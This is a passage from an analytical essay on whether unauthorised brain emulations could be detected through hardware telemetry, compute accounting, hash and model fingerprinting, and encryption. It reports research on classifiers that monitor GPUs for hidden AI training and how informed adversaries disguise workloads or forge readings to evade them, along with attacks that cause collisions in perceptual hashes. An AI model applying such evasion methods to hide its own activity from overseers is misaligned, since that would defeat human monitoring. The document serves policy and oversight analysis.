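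A classifier was then trained on labelled examples to classify 30-second stretches, and it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It misclassified other work as training in 3.06 per cent of cases, which would be a serious problem if nearly all users were innocent. Five-second stretches gave almost the same accuracy, and the classifier did just as well on processor models that were absent from its training examples.

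Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for programs that were not training anything, and 101 had the same balance of arithmetic and memory use as training does. Simple measures would therefore not have been enough, and the classifier had to rely on how the readings changed over time.

The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguise for training workloads, and after each round they retrained the classifier on the new ones. It always recognised disguises it had been trained on. They then tested it on each family after training it only on the others. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent when the disguise's designer had no inside knowledge, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the designer had studied how the classifier worked. At the lowest accuracy, it missed more than half of the hidden training workloads.

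Work spread over several processors was much harder to hide because the traffic between them revealed it. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of such work. This is promising for detecting a large emulation, which would have to run on many processors, but the largest machine in the study had only eight.

All these results assume that nobody can forge the readings, but an operator who controls the whole computer could submit readings from a harmless program. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected hardware that takes the readings, signs them and refuses to start altered monitoring software. This protection is only as good as the hardware's resistance to tampering. The study shows that genuine readings contain enough information, but leaves open whether a regulator could get them from a dishonest owner.

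Whether monitoring works depends on who owns the computer. If the business running Anna rents from a reputable cloud company, the company can take readings that its customer can't control. A host who is complicit can ignore the result. In the solitary case, the employee's computer has no network connection, so it sends no readings to anyone. Monitoring could detect him only if chips were designed to stop working when they failed to report regularly, which would also disable many computers that people keep offline for good reasons.

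### What an emulation might look like from outside

The classifier could use the fact that training an AI model takes about three times as much energy as using it on the same amount of text. Training runs the model forwards to get an answer, as ordinary use does, and then backwards to work out how each internal setting should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. A developer can spread out the extra energy use but cannot eliminate it without giving up the training.

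Running a finished emulation involves no such backward step. If Anna's synapses change as she learns, they change by local rules, as they would in a brain. Building her could involve one, because some newer brain simulators adjust a model to match recordings of real neurons by a method much like AI training. A thief who had stolen only the raw images and recordings might have to do this, and a training detector might flag it. The employee has stolen a finished model, so he can skip this stage.

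A running emulation might still have features of its own:

| Possible sign | Why an emulation might show it | What else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work, day and night | The program updates the brain whether or not anyone talks to it | Weather models, cryptocurrency mining |
| Full memory that hardly changes in size | The brain has a fixed number of neurons and nearly fixed wiring | A large AI model waiting for requests |
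| Heavy memory traffic with little arithmetic | Each signal requires the program to look up thousands of synapses | AI models producing text one word at a time |
| Frequent small messages between processors | Neurons on one processor send signals to neurons on another | Other large scientific simulations |
| A slow rhythm of sleep and waking | Patterns of firing change when a brain sleeps | Any business with busy and quiet hours |

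A combination of signs might identify a running emulation, though no single sign would be enough. A language model serving the public is busiest when its users are awake, whereas Anna's brain would keep working between visits. Cryptocurrency mining uses little memory for the amount of arithmetic it does. A classifier could learn to weigh such differences together, as Rahman and Tajdari's did for AI training.

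Anna's sleep rhythm might show up in her use of computing power, and it would also reveal her speed. If she ran ten times faster than normal, her day would last 2.4 hours, and few other programs are likely to repeat on that schedule. But the rhythm might be faint. It would hardly appear in a simulation that updates every synapse at fixed intervals, since that takes almost the same work however many neurons are firing. The operator could also stop her from sleeping.

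Readings taken once a second would miss most of what is distinctive about a brain. A simulation running at normal speed in steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes 10,000 steps between readings, and only their average would appear. More frequent readings might show more, but they would also make it easier to infer private details of lawful programs, so investigators could not take as many as they liked.

Even a good classifier would probably confuse Anna with a lawful neuroscience simulation. A researcher might simulate a human-sized brain whose wiring is not that of any particular person, as the Digital Twin Brain does on about 14,000 graphics processors. If Anna ran on the same software, the two programs would solve the same equations for similar numbers of neurons. They would differ in their pattern of connections, and it is hard to see how this would show up in temperature or power draw. An investigator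 could tell from these readings that something about the size of a human brain was running, but not whether it emulated a particular person.

More basically, no one has any examples to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari could label their runs because they had started them. Nobody can yet record a human emulation, and the first ones may use chips and methods that do not yet exist. Their study also named no brain simulation among its workloads, so we don't know how their classifier would label one. Scher and Thiergart, who assumed a determined state as the opponent, thought that classification from outward measures would be difficult, but more feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code and so obtain correctly labelled examples. A government could require the first clinics that lawfully run emulations to allow such inspections. It would then know what those clinics' software looked like from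 outside, which might help it recognise emulations run by thieves if they used the same software.

### What the police could do with a match

A match would not show that a crime had taken place, because the readings would not reveal whether the emulation had consented or was suffering. The readings would be more useful if the law required hosts to register every emulation they run. A match with no registered emulation would then give the police a reason to ask questions and perhaps help them get a warrant, but the readings would still not help a registered emulation whose host abused her.

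Registration would also allow "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart describe for AI. A data centre declares what its chips have been doing, lets inspectors check the declarations, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A data centre that hosts emulations could do the same. Suppose it has 100,000 H100-class processors and can account for 99 per cent of their time. If a human emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, the remaining 1 per cent, equivalent to 1,000 processors, could run one hidden copy of Anna at normal speed, or ten copies at a tenth of it.

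This works better for AI than for digital persons. A dangerous training run may need tens of thousands of chips for months, so inspectors can tolerate small gaps in the accounts. A gap of one per cent is enough to hide Anna, and if her needs are nearer 10^15, a thousandth of one per cent might be enough, provided the host had sufficient memory.

### An experiment with today's brain simulations

Researchers could find out now, without emulating a person, whether brain simulations have a recognisable signature. The wiring of the fly's brain is public, a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's brain, and several simulation programs are freely available. Rahman and Tajdari needed only 117 hours of processor time, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the rental price assumed above.

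The experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Run models of fly brains and pieces of mouse brain on several simulation programs, with simple and detailed neurons, and with both fixed-interval and event-driven updates.
2. Run a wide range of other work on the same machines, including AI training, AI models answering requests, weather and molecular simulations, and analysis of large networks such as road maps.
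3. Record the nine readings once a second, along with faster readings, the traffic between processors and the power drawn at the wall socket.
4. Train a classifier on part of the data and test it on simulation programs, processors and brain models that it has not seen.

Power readings from the wall socket are worth including. When Rahman and Tajdari metered 49 of their workloads there, they detected activity elsewhere in the computer that the graphics processor's own readings missed.

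The split between training and test data matters more than the overall score. If the classifier is trained on one simulation program and fails on another, it has been fitted to that program rather than to brain emulation, and a thief could escape detection by using different code. If it is trained on networks of a hundred thousand neurons and fails on networks of a hundred million, there is little reason to expect it to recognise a network of 86 billion.

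The researchers should also compare the fly's real wiring with a random network of the same size and level of activity. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, which seems likely, outward readings will not distinguish a person from a meaningless network of the same scale. Finally, they should compare a resting model with one receiving strong input to test whether the readings reveal anything about what is happening inside, though even a clear difference would be far from detecting pain.

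It would make sense to ask a separate team to try to defeat the classifier, as Rahman and Tajdari did with theirs, only if it had passed these tests. If it could not detect a fly's brain that nobody was trying to hide, it would be unlikely to find Anna.

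## Could an unauthorised copy of a particular person be recognised?

Power and memory readings may show that a machine is running something the size of a human brain, but not whose brain it is. A hosting company that checks its own servers, or an officer with a warrant, can compare the files on the machine with a record of Anna's scan. Internet companies already compare files in this way to find known images of child abuse.

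### Exact codes and tolerant ones

The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which find exact matches, from perceptual hashes, which find very similar images.

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. Identical files always get the same code, and nobody has found two different files with the same code. But changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code, so the new code looks unrelated to the old one. If Anna's model fills 1,000 terabytes, it contains 8 × 10^15 bits, and the employee can defeat the check by changing any one of them. The clinic could register a separate code for each of a million pieces of the file, but a short program could change one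 bit in every piece. Running Anna would also change the file, because her synapses change as she learns.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. The most widely used one for images of child abuse is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieces together the likely steps:

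1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. Divide it into 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide.
3. In each square, measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls, both across and down. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
4. Join the numbers from all the squares into a code of 144 numbers.
5. Measure the distance between this code and each code on the list, and report a match if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

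To find the distance, the program subtracts each number in one code from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. An invented example with a single square shows how this works:

| Picture | Code | Differences from the original | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 10, 200, 90 | none | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 43, 10, 196, 90 | 3, 0, 4, 0 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
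| Another picture | 120, 70, 200, 90 | 80, 60, 0, 0 | √(6,400 + 3,600) = 100 |

With a threshold of 20, the compressed copy matches and the other picture does not. A higher threshold would catch copies with heavier alterations, but it would also produce more false matches.

### How often the codes are wrong

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. With the threshold at 175, it recognised more than 99 per cent of heavily compressed copies and made no false matches. It was less reliable on cropped copies, recognising 56 per cent of those that had lost nine rows and columns of pixels at the edge and none that had lost 19.

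Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran a larger test on about 200,000 celebrity portraits. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair and missed 24 per cent of the near-duplicates. At 175, it wrongly matched 32 pairs and missed 18 per cent. Some of the near-duplicates were separate shots in almost the same pose, which makes this a harder test than recognising compressed copies.

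They contrast their results with a widely repeated claim that PhotoDNA makes one false match in 50 billion. They trace that figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he got it, though *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) mentions large private tests that gave about the same figure. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. Comparing every portrait with every other takes about 20 billion comparisons, so one false match among them is close to the claimed rate per comparison. But a company compares each picture with a whole list. At one false match in 20 billion comparisons, an innocent portrait checked against ten million others would have about one chance in 2,000 of matching at least one of them.

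NeuralHash, which Apple designed to check photos on iPhones under a plan it later withdrew, did worse. It uses a neural network to reduce each picture to 96 bits. If those bits were independent and evenly spread, it would take about 280 trillion pictures to find two different ones with the same code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first such collision after about 70,000 portraits. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) reports that others had already found collisions in 2021 by searching public image collections. Collisions are even easier to create deliberately. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports altering pictures, often almost invisibly, so that about 90 per cent of them took on the code of a different picture.

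Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no collisions among photographs without people. Faces resemble each other much more than random pictures do, so their codes cluster. NeuralHash's 96 bits distinguished portraits only about as well as 31 independent bits would, and PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits, at the stricter threshold, only about as well as 34. Human brains also share a common plan, so a code that seems long enough to tell people apart may still match two different people.

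### Fingerprints from brain scans

Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* describes the best-known attempt to identify people by their brains, a 2015 study by Emily Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues at Yale. They scanned 126 healthy young adults with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to where the brain is active. They divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely the activity of every pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 numbers per scan. They then took a scan from one session and looked for the most similar scan among those from another session.

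When the person was resting in both sessions, the closest match was the right person 93 to 94 per cent of the time. When the person was doing something different in each session, the figure was between 54 and 87 per cent. Comparing only a network of regions involved in attention worked better than comparing the whole brain, and identified the right person 98 to 99 per cent of the time at rest.

Later work confirms the effect. *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) used about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections could be enough to identify someone. The review *Brain Fingerprinting* (Preti, Van De Ville and Amico, 2025) reports that the patterns stay stable over years, but that changing scanners makes people harder to identify.

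Accuracy varies widely between groups and methods. *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* applied a standard analysis to five smaller collections of scans and identified between 42 and 77 per cent of people. Dividing the brain into 1,000 regions raised this to between 68 and 94 per cent. In the pooled collections, accuracy fell from 70 per cent in groups of 20 people to 53 per cent among all 264, and a register of emulations might contain millions.

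In all these studies, the task was also easier than the one police would face. The right person was always in the group, so the program only had to choose the closest match. Police who found an unknown emulation would also need to know when it was not a copy of anyone in the group.

The larger difficulty is that functional MRI works on a living brain, while Anna's stolen scan is a file. The file has no blood flow, and it has no activity until somebody runs it. Investigators could start the emulation, average its simulated activity over the same 268 regions and compare the result with a scan taken while Anna was alive, but running her without consent is one of the acts the law forbids. If she is already running, they could measure her activity without starting her. In either case, the comparison would work only if the emulation reproduced these large-scale rhythms faithfully.

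### Fingerprints from wiring

A stored emulation contains the brain's wiring, which is a more promising basis for a fingerprint. The evidence that wiring differs between individuals comes from very small animals. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published maps of the brains of eight roundworms of different ages. The worms were genetically identical and had the same few hundred nerve cells, yet roughly 40 per cent of the connections between pairs of cells were not present in every worm. These connections were mostly weak and accounted for a much smaller share of the synapses.

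In 2024 Philipp Schlegel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the wiring of two adult fruit flies. A connection of more than ten synapses in one fly had more than a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the other, while weaker connections were much less consistent. Some of the differences may be mapping errors. But if genetically identical worms differ this much, the scans of identical twins should be easy to tell apart.

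The comparison is simpler for Anna in one respect, because a copy of her scan has the same neurons as the original. The individual neurons of two different people can't be paired up this way, since humans don't have a fixed set of named cells as worms do. Suppose the clinic chooses 1,000 pairs of neighbouring neurons in Anna's scan, half of them connected, and a register records which ones are. A fresh copy would match the record on all 1,000. If a program paired a stranger's neurons with hers by position, the stranger's scan would match on about 500 by chance. With a threshold of 700, the probability of a false match would be less than one in 10^35.

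That figure assumes that the 1,000 answers are independent, which the results for portraits give some reason to doubt. If the answers overlapped as much as PhotoDNA's bits did, they would be worth only about 30 independent ones. A register of a million people would then produce a false match for roughly one unregistered emulation in a thousand. Nobody can tell which figure is nearer the truth until researchers have mapped several whole human brains.

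### When the copy has changed

Anna's copy may have lived for years since the theft. Suppose, for illustration, that in each year of her experience five per cent of the recorded pairs that still reflect the scan become random. Her agreement with the scan would fall below 700 after about 18 years, or less than two calendar years if she ran at ten times human speed. The clinic could slow the loss by choosing connections that rarely change in adults. An operator who resets her after each customer would make her easier to recognise, because she would stay close to the original scan.

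A brain fingerprint can fail badly when the brain is developing quickly. *The confound of head position in within-session connectome fingerprinting in infants* reports that comparing functional scans from different sessions correctly identified only 3 of 44 babies. Comparing two halves of the same session identified 84 to 91 per cent, though the babies' unchanged head position may have helped. An adult's wiring should change much more slowly, but an operator who can edit Anna could change hers as fast as he liked.

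The best evidence on deliberately altered copies comes from AI models. Like an emulation, a model is a large file of numbers that people can copy and modify, and its developer may want to prove that a rival's model descends from it. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the numbers in two models directly. Training gives even unrelated models of the same general design some shared structure, so the researchers first remove it and then compare what remains.

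In their benchmarks, the resulting score perfectly separated a model's descendants from models with other origins. The descendants had been changed by further training, by removing some of their connections, or by rounding their numbers to save space. A thief might well remove connections and round numbers in Anna's model to fit it on cheaper hardware. The method also correctly identified three of ten public models as related to LLaMA-2 and the other seven as unrelated.

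The score did not count a model as a descendant if it had only learned to imitate another model's answers. This is the right result for an AI trained on Anna's diary, which does not contain her mind. The result is more worrying if someone trains a new network to reproduce the activity of her neurons, because that network might be conscious and remember her life, yet share too little of her file to match.

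File formats are another difficulty, because Thakur and Khoury's method requires two models with compatible structures. If the employee converts Anna to another simulation program, the new file may list her neurons in a different order and describe each one with different equations. A checker would have to understand the format and rebuild the network before comparing the two. Some summary statistics don't depend on the order. For example, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring how widely the numbers vary in each layer of a model. But the same statistics for two human brains might be too similar to tell the brains apart.

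A thief might also use only part of Anna, such as the regions that hold her professional skills. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that can detect AI models blended from several others. The blending methods mostly take a weighted average of the parent models, so the result's fingerprint is the same weighted average of the parents' fingerprints. In one test the tool recovered the averaging weights to within 0.011. It can also return no verdict when the evidence is weak, which is useful because its results might lead to a police raid.

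Averaging two brains would probably produce nothing that worked, so a thief would be more likely to transplant an entire region. Fingerprinting each region separately could reveal the transplant. The legislature would still have to decide how much of Anna a program must contain before running it counts as running her. A fragment might be valuable to the thief without being a person.

### Recognising her by her answers

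Investigators may be able to identify a copy without reading the file. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that traces an AI model's ancestry from its answers to questions. *TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 fixed questions to a model and examines which words it was close to choosing. The results match the known family relationships between models, but according to the paper, evidence from a model's outputs cannot reliably establish its exact origin.

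A person's memories are more distinctive than a model's general knowledge. The clinic could ask Anna to record her answers to a few hundred private questions and seal them. In the commercial case, an undercover officer could then buy a session and ask some of the questions. Correct answers about things she had never told anyone would be strong evidence that the business was running her and not an imitation. Wrong or missing answers would not prove that it was running somebody else, because the operator could alter her memories or end the session. The operator would also see the questions, so the officer could use each one only once.

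### Lawful and unlawful copies

A fingerprint identifies a person but does not show what she has consented to. Suppose Anna later allows a hospital in Hamburg to run one copy of her for a year. The hospital's copy and the thief's copy would match her scan equally well. A checker would therefore need a register of permissions as well as a list of fingerprints. The register would record each person's authorised hosts, the number of copies allowed and the dates.

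With such a register, a match on a rented server abroad would immediately be suspicious because no entry would cover it. A second copy on the hospital's own machines would be harder to notice. Each authorised run could carry a signed number that the host reports regularly, so two runs with the same number would stand out. This method fails if the hospital reports only one of its two runs.

The register would also have to be updated if Anna withdrew her permission or the lawful copy wished to move to another host. If the copy can change her own entry, a captor who gains control of her can force her to authorise him. Requiring a trusted person outside the host to approve each change would make this harder, but it would also slow down a copy who wanted to leave a bad host.

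### Protecting the register

A thief who obtained the register would learn which people are worth stealing and where their lawful copies run. The fingerprints might also reveal personal traits. Finn and colleagues found that the patterns they used to identify people also helped predict scores on reasoning tests, though not accurately enough for a psychologist to rely on. A fingerprint made from wiring might one day reveal a person's illness or temperament.

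It is unclear how much an outsider can learn from a perceptual hash. Steinebach mentions experiments that rebuilt images from PhotoDNA hashes, but asks how much of the result came from the hashes rather than the pictures used to train the rebuilding program. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a third method resisted attempts to reconstruct the original. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that a longer hash might reduce false matches but also reveals more about the picture. Likewise, recording 1,000 of a brain's connections would distinguish people better than recording 50, but would expose more about each person.

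Cryptography can reduce the exposure through private matching, which lets two parties compare codes without showing them to each other. In a simple version, each side scrambles codes with its own secret key, and scrambling with both keys gives the same result in either order:

1. The host computes the fingerprint of a file, scrambles it with its key and sends it to the register.
2. The register scrambles it again with its own key and sends it back.
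3. The register also sends its whole list, scrambled once with its key.
4. The host scrambles each entry on the list with its key and looks for one that equals the twice-scrambled fingerprint.

The host learns whether there is a match without revealing its fingerprint to the register, and it cannot read the other entries. This version finds only exact matches, so detecting a changed copy would require slower and more complicated methods.

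Private matching does not protect the register from its own staff or from anyone who breaks into it. It also lets a thief pose as a host, check Anna's file, alter it and check again until it no longer matches. The register could limit the number of checks and let only licensed hosts make them, but a corrupt host could still sell its access. In the version above, only the host learns of a match, so a complicit host could say nothing. Apple's design gave the result to the company instead, but only after about 30 of a user's photos had matched. A stolen person is a single file, so a register would need a different rule. For example, it could divide each brain into 100 regions and reveal a match only if 30 of them matched.

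Steinebach notes that someone could repurpose a system that detects abuse images just by replacing its list of codes. A government could similarly misuse a register of brains, or inspection software, by adding the fingerprints of dissidents.

### Who could make the comparison

In the commercial case, matching could help if the employee used a reputable host that checked its customers' files, but he can choose one that does not. In the solitary case, nobody can compare the file with anything until the police search his home. Officers could then learn from a match that the disks held a person, and which one, but they could not match an encrypted copy.

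A register also protects only the people in it. PhotoDNA cannot recognise a new image of abuse until someone finds it and adds its code to the list. A clinic can avoid this delay by registering a patient on the day of the scan, before any theft. But if a clinic scanned someone secretly and never registered them, checking a copy of that person against the register would not identify it.

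## Can encryption keep inspectors out?

A host can compare a customer's file with Anna's fingerprint only if it can read the file. An inspector looking for signs of pain and an officer with a warrant also need to read it. Encryption can stop all three, but how well it works depends on whether Anna is stored, in transit or running.

Ordinary encryption protects data that people store or send, as the Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains. An encrypted disk hides a stored scan, and an encrypted connection hides a customer's visit from eavesdroppers. Neither hides a running mind, because an ordinary processor must decrypt data before computing with it. While Anna runs, her thoughts are readable somewhere in the machine's memory, which is one reason police try to seize computers that are still switched on. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only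 inside a protected part of the hardware, while homomorphic encryption eliminates it by computing on data without decrypting it.

### Protected memory and signed statements

According to Intel's *Encrypted Computing*, confidential computing keeps data encrypted for as long as possible before the processor works on it. The chip encrypts the protected area's memory with a key it never releases. The machine's owner can switch the program off, but can copy its memory only in encrypted form.

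A customer who rents such a machine needs to know that the protection is real and which program is running inside it. Remote attestation provides this in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The customer sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
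4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
5. The customer checks the signature against the certificate, and the hash against the program he expected. If both are correct, he sends the key to his data.

In the commercial case, the employee could be that customer, renting protected machines from a respectable cloud company. The company could not check Anna's file against a register, and it could give the police nothing readable even under a court order.

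But Anna could use the same procedure. Her guardian could withhold the key to her file until the chip proved that the host was running the software she had agreed to. A regulator could also require hosts to prove that they run only approved emulation software. That software might block any scan from starting without a valid permission and give every resident a way to contact people outside. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for testing AI models, in which only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side sees the other's secrets. The regulator could then check that a host was obeying the rules without reading any resident's mind.

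Everyone involved has to trust the chip maker above all, because anyone who controls its signing keys can make a fake chip that produces valid attestations for any program. A government could order the company to make one. Everyone must also trust whoever wrote and checked the approved software, because attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to the machines broke several of these protections. Privacy Guides' *Intel's Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) also mentions earlier leaks to attackers with such access. A host always has physical access, so an honest host might be able to help the police reach Anna, but a dishonest one might read a resident's mind or send the regulator false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

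In the solitary case, the employee has no host to hide from, so he needs only ordinary disk encryption. A raid would defeat that encryption if the computer were unlocked at the time.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption relies on mathematics instead of protected hardware. Suppose the secret key is the number 1,009, and its owner encrypts a small number by adding a random multiple of the key:

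| | Real value | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 5 + 37 × 1,009 = 37,338 |
| Second number | 8 | 8 + 52 × 1,009 = 52,476 |
| Sum | 13 | 37,338 + 52,476 = 89,814 |

The host adds the two large numbers without knowing what they stand for. The owner divides the total by 1,009 and finds a remainder of 13, the right answer. The host can also multiply the large numbers, which gives 1,959,348,888 and leaves a remainder of 40. Any calculation can be built from additions and multiplications, so a host could in principle run a whole brain this way.

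This toy version is easy to break because someone who knows a few of the original numbers can work out the key. Practical schemes add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow as the host computes, so the host must regularly refresh the numbers with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, says that unless someone cracks the encryption, the host learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. Physical access to the chip doesn't change this. But the host can usually still see which calculations it is performing, so it might recognise a program that simulates 86 billion neurons without being able to tell whose they are.

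### What a hidden emulation would cost

Today's processors take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer to compute on encrypted data than on unencrypted data, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. Recent tests on Llama 3 8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers, allow a closer estimate.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, a system for running the model on encrypted text. It processed 128 encrypted tokens (words or pieces of words) in 366 seconds on one H100 processor, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and number of tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Better software had therefore made the work about 17 times faster than the earlier method on the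 same type of chip.

Processing a token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers, so 128 tokens need about 2 × 10^12 operations. At the speed You and colleagues reached, one H100 performs about 2 × 10^10 useful operations per second on encrypted data. Its theoretical speed on ordinary data is about 46,000 times higher. On the low estimate that a human emulation needs 10^15 operations per second, running Anna under encryption would take about 46,000 H100s. They would draw 32 megawatts before cooling, and renting them at two dollars an hour each would cost about $800 million a year. Without encryption, Anna would need one H100 on the same estimate, at $17,500 a year.

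The overhead would probably be much higher, because these tests encrypted the user's text but not the model. Anna's wiring is the secret, so the operator would have to encrypt the model too. *fhe-llm-demo* does this, but only for a toy model with a vocabulary of 65 tokens and 20 memorised questions.

The low estimate also relies on event-driven updates, but a host that cannot see which neurons are firing cannot tell which synapses to skip. Updating every synapse at fixed intervals would take about 10^18 operations per second, or 46 million H100s.

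Memory is another obstacle. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that encrypted processing with Llama 3 8B needs 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times the model's normal size. They reduced this more than a hundredfold, but with a method designed for unencrypted models. If Anna's 1,000 terabytes grew by the same factor, she would need seven million terabytes.

More chips would not fully solve the speed problem either, because each moment of Anna's life depends on the one before. Jayashankar and colleagues' fastest bootstrapping took 7.5 milliseconds. If every 0.1-millisecond step needed one refresh, she would run at least 75 times slower than normal and experience less than five days in a year. In results from You and colleagues, going from one H100 to eight cut bootstrapping time only from 18.8 to 11.5 milliseconds.

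Special chips may help less than their headline figures suggest. Intel's Heracles chip computes on encrypted data about 5,000 times faster than the company's best general-purpose processors, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use*. But graphics processors such as the H100 are also much faster than general-purpose ones. Jayashankar and colleagues got their graphics processors to within a factor of 4.4 of the best special-chip design they compared. *“长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术* (田, 2026) reports a newer Chinese chip that is more than ten times as efficient as existing designs, which would still leave most of the gap.

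Even at the low estimate, encrypted computing would have to improve 46,000-fold before the employee could run Anna under encryption on a single processor. If it improved at the same rate as peak processing speed, which has roughly tripled every two years, that would take about 20 years. Better software could shorten that time, especially if someone found a way to skip inactive synapses that took little computation and didn't reveal which synapses were inactive.

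Companies already have a commercial reason to make encrypted computing cheaper. On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that works on encrypted prompts. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second, and De Poorter's *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) says it runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors. Belfort hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. Even if it succeeds, an emulation would still need far more computing power than a small language model. For now, a captor who wants to hide Anna from his host would do much better with confidential computing.

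### Whether an encrypted person is conscious

If someone did run Anna under homomorphic encryption, anyone without the key would see only random-looking numbers. *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* recounts that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, asked whether an encrypted simulation would be conscious if its key were lost. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor argues that it probably would be.

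Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer program can be conscious, then changes the situation step by step, starting with someone who encrypts the program but keeps the key beside the computer. She thinks this makes no more difference than running a program inside another program. She also imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers so that they can work without experiencing it. When the company decrypts the results, it may find that the workers have written papers about consciousness, and it would be strange if nobody had been conscious while writing them.

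Next, someone moves the key away from the computer, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light year away. If consciousness ended at some point, bringing the key back a centimetre would restore it. Finally, someone destroys the distant key. Taylor finds it hard to believe that this could instantly end an experience a light year away. And if someone later guessed the key, the experience would presumably have to start again.

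The conclusion is troubling because the encrypted mind would know what it was experiencing, but someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not work this out in any practical amount of time. Taylor considers three explanations: minds may contain facts that nobody could efficiently derive even from complete knowledge of reality, reality may have more computing power than physics allows, or reality may contain information that physics leaves out.

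Several readers found no problem with the first explanation. J Bostock saw no reason why someone who knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Another reader compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The air and light determine how a rainbow looks to an observer, but computing its appearance from every particle might be impossibly hard, and nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that computing the rainbow's appearance may be difficult but is not obviously as hard as breaking a code. In a later comment on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, she wrote that she does not find encrypted consciousness paradoxical.

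The rainbow reply is persuasive in Anna's case. An outsider's inability to read her experience is no evidence that she has none. A sceptic can still reject the first assumption and argue that if such scrambled numbers cannot be conscious, no program can, but that objection would apply to protecting any emulation, encrypted or not.

Taylor's argument also helps locate Anna. If moving the key makes no difference, her experience happens on the computer that runs her, not wherever somebody decrypts the results. A captor in Munich who keeps the key there but runs her on a server in another country would be tormenting her in that other country.

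### What a court could establish

Suppose police seize a computer that is running Anna under encryption, and the employee refuses to give up the key. Prosecutors could still show that he copied her scan and that the machine was running a program that simulates a human brain. If he had no other scan, they might be able to prove that he ran her without authorisation. They could hardly prove torture, because without the key they couldn't tell it from a peaceful afternoon.

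A legislature could avoid the philosophical dispute by stating that running a scan under encryption counts as running it. It could also require a licence to run any human emulation on encrypted data. The prosecution would then need to identify the program and show that its operator had no licence, but would not need to prove who was being emulated or what she felt.

If investigators find the key, the evidence becomes very strong, because a 256-bit key would practically never turn a random file into a working human brain by accident. Such a key can turn a file into at most 2^256 different results, a tiny fraction of the possible contents of a 1,000-terabyte file. The defence might argue that the right key can make any random file look like a brain, but that is true only if the key is about as long as the file.

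The police also have a good idea of where to look for the key. To watch Anna or talk to her, a captor has to decrypt something, so the key must be available wherever he does it. In the commercial case, each customer's session has to be decrypted somewhere, which gives an undercover officer something to trace.

In a reply to Taylor, one reader suggested that someone with the public key, which allows encryption but not decryption, could encrypt a copy of himself and run it alongside the hidden mind. An inspector program could enter Anna's encrypted world this way and see whether she was suffering, but its report would also come out encrypted, and only the captor could read it. The reader later doubted that an observer could always obtain the public key from the material a host needs for its calculations.

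### Who holds the key

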